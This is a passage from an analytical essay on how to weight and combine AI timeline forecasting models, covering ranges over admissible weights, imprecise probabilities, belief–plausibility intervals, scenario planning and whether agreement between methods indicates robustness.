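Weighting on growth does worse than equal weights in two cases and no better in the third, so we can see that this scheme fails without waiting a year for data. It might pass with other models. The test is better at rejecting a bad scheme than at confirming a good one. Knutti and colleagues caution that it is less informative when there are few models or when the models share a flaw, and both are likely here.

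SSHAC's separation of roles would also be fairly easy to copy. The AI Futures Project built three methods for setting the compute requirement and then weighted them itself. It could instead argue for the methods in front of evaluators from other organisations, who would set the weights and publish their reasons. A small panel could do this over a few workshops, without the expense of a full study for a nuclear plant.

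Climate researchers still use models that run too hot, and timeline forecasters could borrow their method. Carbon Brief recommends looking at what each model projects for a world 2 °C warmer, whatever year the model reaches that point, and estimating the year separately. Similarly, a timeline model with an implausible date for the Automated Coder may still give a reasonable estimate of the time from there to TAI.

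Knutti and colleagues also ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted result next to the weighted one, explain why each measure is relevant to the projection, and test how much the result depends on those choices. For Epoch AI's five models, that would mean publishing 20% next to 29% for 2050, along with the 16% and 41% from its two most extreme reviewers.

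## Is it better to report a range than a weighted average?

A reader could accept everything above and still conclude that there is no good enough reason to prefer one set of weights to another. A figure like 29% by 2050 would then be more precise than the evidence allows. The obvious alternative is to publish the five probabilities in Epoch AI's table: 47%, 11%, 8%, 25% and 8%.

Reporting a range along with each model's estimate keeps the disagreement visible and lets readers trace each number to its assumptions. But readers who need one number will have to produce it themselves. Some will take the middle figure, 11%. Others will notice that four of the five models give 25% or less and decide that TAI by 2050 is unlikely. Both shortcuts count every model equally, so publishing a duplicate of an existing model can change the result.

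### The range over all weights

A forecaster can also report the lowest and highest weighted average probabilities that any admissible weights would give. If all weights are admissible, these are the lowest and highest probabilities from the individual models, because a weighted average can't fall outside the numbers being averaged.

| TAI by | Lowest | With Epoch AI's weights | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
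| 2030 | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| 2050 | 8% | 29% | 47% |
| 2100 | 15% | 51% | 88% |

Ten more copies of biological anchors would leave this range unchanged, which is an advantage over equal weights. But a single extreme model can widen it. A sixth model that gave a 90% chance of TAI by 2050 would make the range 8% to 90%, even if it were badly built. The forecaster couldn't reduce that model's influence without starting to weight the models.

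The range covers uncertainty about the weights but treats each model's own numbers as fixed, so it also isn't a confidence interval. The range for 2030 is narrow because all five models gave low probabilities, not because anyone had good evidence that the chance was below 8%. If correcting the inputs to biological anchors raises its figure for 2050 to 80%, as in the earlier illustration, no weighting of the original numbers could have produced that figure.

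Partial agreement about the weights can narrow the range a lot. Suppose reviewers agree only on a ranking in which biological anchors gets at least as much weight as semi-informative priors, semi-informative priors at least as much as phase transitions, and phase transitions at least as much as either of the other two. The lowest possible figure for 2050 rises from 8% to 18.5%, because biological anchors must get at least as much weight as any of the pessimistic models. If the reviewers also agree that no model should get a weight above 0.6, the highest possible figure falls from 47% to 34%. A ranking and a cap are still judgments, but people may find them easier to agree on than five exact weights.

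### Sets of probabilities

Separate ranges for each year don't show which values can occur together. The upper ends in the table are 47% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, but no set of weights gives both. Reaching 47% by 2050 requires putting all the weight on biological anchors, which gives 78% by 2100.

Keeping the whole set of distributions avoids this. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a view, which it attributes to Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, that a rational person's beliefs can consist of a family of probability functions when the evidence doesn't support a single one. For timeline models, the family is

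$$\mathcal{P} = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i P_i \;:\; w \in W \Big\},$$

where $W$ contains the admissible weights. If $W$ contains one set of weights, this is an ordinary weighted average. At the other extreme, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains, a family containing every possible distribution represents complete ignorance.

A forecaster who allows every weight from 0 to 1 can't learn from evidence which model is better. Suppose new data are four times as likely under model A as under model B. If A's weight was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, Bayes' theorem moves it to between 0.5 and 0.94. If it was anywhere from 0 to 1, it stays anywhere from 0 to 1, because no finite amount of evidence moves a weight of exactly 0 or 1. The data still change each model's own forecast, but not the range of weights. So a forecaster who declines to choose weights now,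 and hopes a track record will supply them later, has to start with a range that stops short of 0 and 1.

Sets are also harder to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that ordinary scoring rules have to be extended to account for every distribution in the set. If TAI arrives by 2050, the logarithmic score is −0.76 for a forecast of 47% and −2.53 for one of 8%, so a forecaster who gave a range of 8% to 47% has no single score. Using the best score in the range would reward people for making their ranges as wide as possible, while using the worst would penalise them for giving a range.

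### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a different kind of interval, which runs from "belief" to "plausibility". If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because at most four sides could have stars. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

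Each assessment divides a total of one into certainty that the event will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$, and plausibility is $1-N$. For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Someone who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the first case they have strong evidence against a catastrophe, and in the second they have hardly any evidence either way. A single probability doesn't show that difference, so Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

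To apply this to biological anchors, suppose an analyst considers the model 50% reliable. Its 47% chance of TAI by 2050 becomes

$$C = 0.5 \times 0.47 = 0.235, \qquad N = 0.5 \times 0.53 = 0.265, \qquad I = 0.5.$$

Belief in TAI by 2050 is 23.5% and plausibility is 73.5%. The analyst could then add another model using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the two assessments together, throws out the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If the other model is an exact copy of biological anchors, then before rescaling

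$$C = 0.235^2 + 2(0.235)(0.5) = 0.290, \qquad N = 0.265^2 + 2(0.265)(0.5) = 0.335, \qquad I = 0.25.$$

The contradictory combinations make up the remaining 0.125. Dividing by 0.875 gives a belief of 33% and a plausibility of 62%. The interval shrinks from 50 points to 29, although the copy added no new evidence.

Lohn says that Dempster's rule is for independent assessments. When experts have relied on the same evidence, he recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging. Pooling two copies of the same assessment would leave the interval unchanged. Yager's rule, which treats contradictions as ignorance, gives an interval of 29% to 66% here. Lohn adds that the rules can produce different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that no rule suits every case. The analyst therefore has to judge how independent the models are before combining them.

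A reliability of 50% is also no better founded than a weight of 0.50, because none of the timeline models' predicted arrival dates has been checked. Lohn suggests that judging an expert's reliability may be easier than judging the claim itself, as it can be with a witness in court, but a court can often check other things the witness has said.

The method deals well with the possibility that none of the models is right. If a reviewer reserves 20% for that possibility, without saying when TAI arrives in those cases, the belief is 23% and the plausibility is 43%. But Lohn's formula for turning an assessment back into a probability, $C/(C+N)$, returns 29%, the same figure as before the reviewer reserved anything, so the interval helps only people who don't convert it to a single probability.

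### RAND's case for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments not to optimise around a specific date. They justify this in their chapter on validation by noting the lack of resolved forecasts and citing an analysis of 95 past predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They rate trends in computation and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates as having low robustness.

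The chapter also finds "no empirical basis" for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters when predicting AGI. That is true of arrival dates, though forecasting tournaments now provide some evidence about nearer questions. Sarma and colleagues' research agenda includes more tournaments, on milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also includes work on turning forecasters' results into weights for longer forecasts, which they call an open problem.

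In the meantime, they want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Some measures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others depend on the date, and governments should revisit those as evidence comes in. For example, if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, planners would need to reconsider the assumptions behind the later scenarios.

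Sarma and colleagues also recommend independent validation of the influential models. Researchers would replicate biological anchors and similar models, test their sensitivity to each parameter, build competitors with different structures and try to make the forecasts fail. A shared catalogue would list each model's assumptions, so that people could see which assumptions lead to different dates. The validators should be independent of the organisations whose futures the models forecast.

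This would be worth doing whatever one thinks of weights, but scenarios don't remove the need for them. A government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on a 2028 scenario and how much on a 2045 one. Sarma and colleagues recognise that over-preparing has downsides, and that pointing to catastrophic risks could justify almost any precaution. They still want security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do more harm than building evaluation capacity too early. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on early arrival being likely enough to justify the preparation.

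### When the weights change the decision

People who build explicit models give a similar reply to anyone who refuses to assign weights. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that everyone who forms an overall view has to weigh many considerations, and that a model lets them do this "transparently and explicitly" instead of in their heads.

A hypothetical government programme is worth 100 if TAI arrives by 2050 and nothing otherwise. If it costs $c$ and the probability of TAI by 2050 is $p$, its expected net value is $100p - c$. The table gives that value for three costs.

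| Cost | Lowest probability (8%) | Equal weights (20%) | Epoch AI's weights (29%) | Highest probability (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +15 | +24 | +42 |
| 25 | −17 | −5 | +4 | +22 |
| 60 | −52 | −40 | −31 | −13 |

The government should start the programme under every admissible weighting if it costs 5 and under none if it costs 60, so in either case arguing about the weights would be a waste of time. At a cost of 25, it should start the programme if it trusts Epoch AI's weights but not if it prefers equal ones.

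Under Joyce's version of the theory, a person must prefer one act to another only when it has the higher expected value under *every* distribution in the set. This settles the cases with costs of 5 and 60 but not the one in between. A stricter rule, interval dominance, requires the worst expected value of one act to exceed the best expected value of the other, so it can miss obvious choices. Suppose a rival programme also costs 5 but is worth only 90 if TAI arrives. The original programme is better under every weighting, but interval dominance doesn't recommend it because its range of 3 to 42 overlaps with the rival's range of 2.2 to 37.3. This is a practical reason to keep the whole set instead of only its ends.

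Other rules always give an answer, but they implicitly weight the models. Choosing the act with the best worst case means not starting the programme that costs 25, since starting it could have an expected value of −17. The government would make the same choice if it put all the weight on models that give 8%. Minimising the largest possible regret means starting the programme, because wrongly starting it loses 17 in expected value, while wrongly rejecting it forgoes 22. That rule amounts to using a probability of 27.5%, halfway between the lowest and the highest.

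Rejecting all weights therefore doesn't help a government that has to make this decision. If it considers only biological anchors and semi-informative priors and starts the programme at a cost of 25, it is acting as if biological anchors deserved a weight of at least 0.39. Critics can dispute that number more easily than an official's unexplained feeling that the programme is worth the money. It seems best to calculate the range first, and to argue about weights only if different values in the range would lead to different decisions.

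Even large disagreements about dates may not affect what people should do. In the comments on the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had grown when measured as a ratio. One author replied that medians of one day and ten days would have very similar implications for action, but still found it somewhat concerning that the gap in years hadn't closed.

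### Is agreement a substitute for weights?

If all the models give about the same date, the weights hardly matter. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project found that its three ways of setting the compute requirement (coding uplift, revenue and time horizon) gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The project took this as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had given nearly the same answer "independently", which made him slightly more confident.

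But methods can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose each method's error, in years, is the sum of an error $s$ that all the methods share and an error $u_i$ of its own. The difference between two methods is then

$$(s + u_i) - (s + u_j) = u_i - u_j.$$

The gap between methods doesn't reveal an error they all share, because that error shifts every estimate by the same amount. If the methods' own errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of one year, two methods will typically differ by about 1.4 years, however large the shared error is. The average of three methods is typically wrong by about seven months if there is no shared error, and by about three years if the shared error is three years.

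The same people chose the parameters for all three methods. Each method sets the compute requirement in the same model, which then calculates the date from the same projections of computation and labour and the same feedback loop. Halstead noted that nobody had updated those projections since December and that he now expected more investment. If the three requirements are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 orders of magnitude away and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the dates are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 years away. If effective compute grows by only half an order of magnitude a year, the dates are 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4 years away. The methods still roughly agree, but all three original dates were about three years too early.

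Kokotajlo also saw a convergence with the AI 2027 scenario, in which an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace. He helped write that scenario, and the 75% estimate is partly based on revenue and research speed-up, so the scenario is hardly a fourth independent method.

The agreement is some evidence, because surveys of programmers, company accounts and METR's tests are different measurements that could have implied very different requirements. It is weaker evidence if the authors were free to choose parameters that produced a familiar date. The time-horizon method leaves a lot of freedom, since METR found that one parameter could move its date by two decades. The authors attempted blinding but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore modest evidence about the requirement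 and almost none about the shared projections. Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence seems about right.

The same project had used two methods in April 2025, described in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). One extrapolated time horizons, and the other added up the time needed for the steps between passing a research-engineering benchmark and doing the real job. Every version of both methods put 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. But both methods assumed that software research wouldn't get harder as it advanced. When Lifland corrected this assumption in May, his median moved 13 months later with the time-horizon method and 8 months later with the other. The agreement between the methods couldn't have revealed the mistake, because both contained it.

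The forecasts varied more between people than between methods. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 16 months apart. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting group FutureSearch used the benchmark method with its own estimates and got January 2032, three years later than Lifland's median from the same method. Much of the difference came from judgments about particular steps. For example, FutureSearch allowed 18 months of progress for AI to learn to work without external feedback, while Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three. FutureSearch's date now looks late, but its forecast showed how much the earlier agreement had depended on who chose the inputs.

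Philosophers have studied the same problem in climate science. *When Climate Models Agree* (2022) sets out conditions under which agreement between models would make a prediction more credible, and concludes that today's climate models don't meet them. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses under consideration are mutually exclusive, and that the models themselves aren't at fault. "TAI by 2050" and "TAI by 2100" are not mutually exclusive, because the first implies the second. Two models can agree on TAI by 2100 and still predict dates fifty years apart. Agreement on a date between 2027 and 2029, when the alternatives are 2030 to 2034 and after 2034, would be much more informative to a planner.

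Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But survey respondents and prediction-market traders follow the same AI news, and some have read the same timeline models. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters' shared social networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors, and they ask for more varied methods to find out whether the convergence reflects "genuine signal or shared blind spots".

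A better test of the AI Futures Project's three methods would be to give each one to a separate team. Each team would make its own projection of computation and write down its threshold for an Automated Coder before calculating a date. If the dates were still close, that would be good evidence for them. FutureSearch's results suggest that the dates would probably differ by years.
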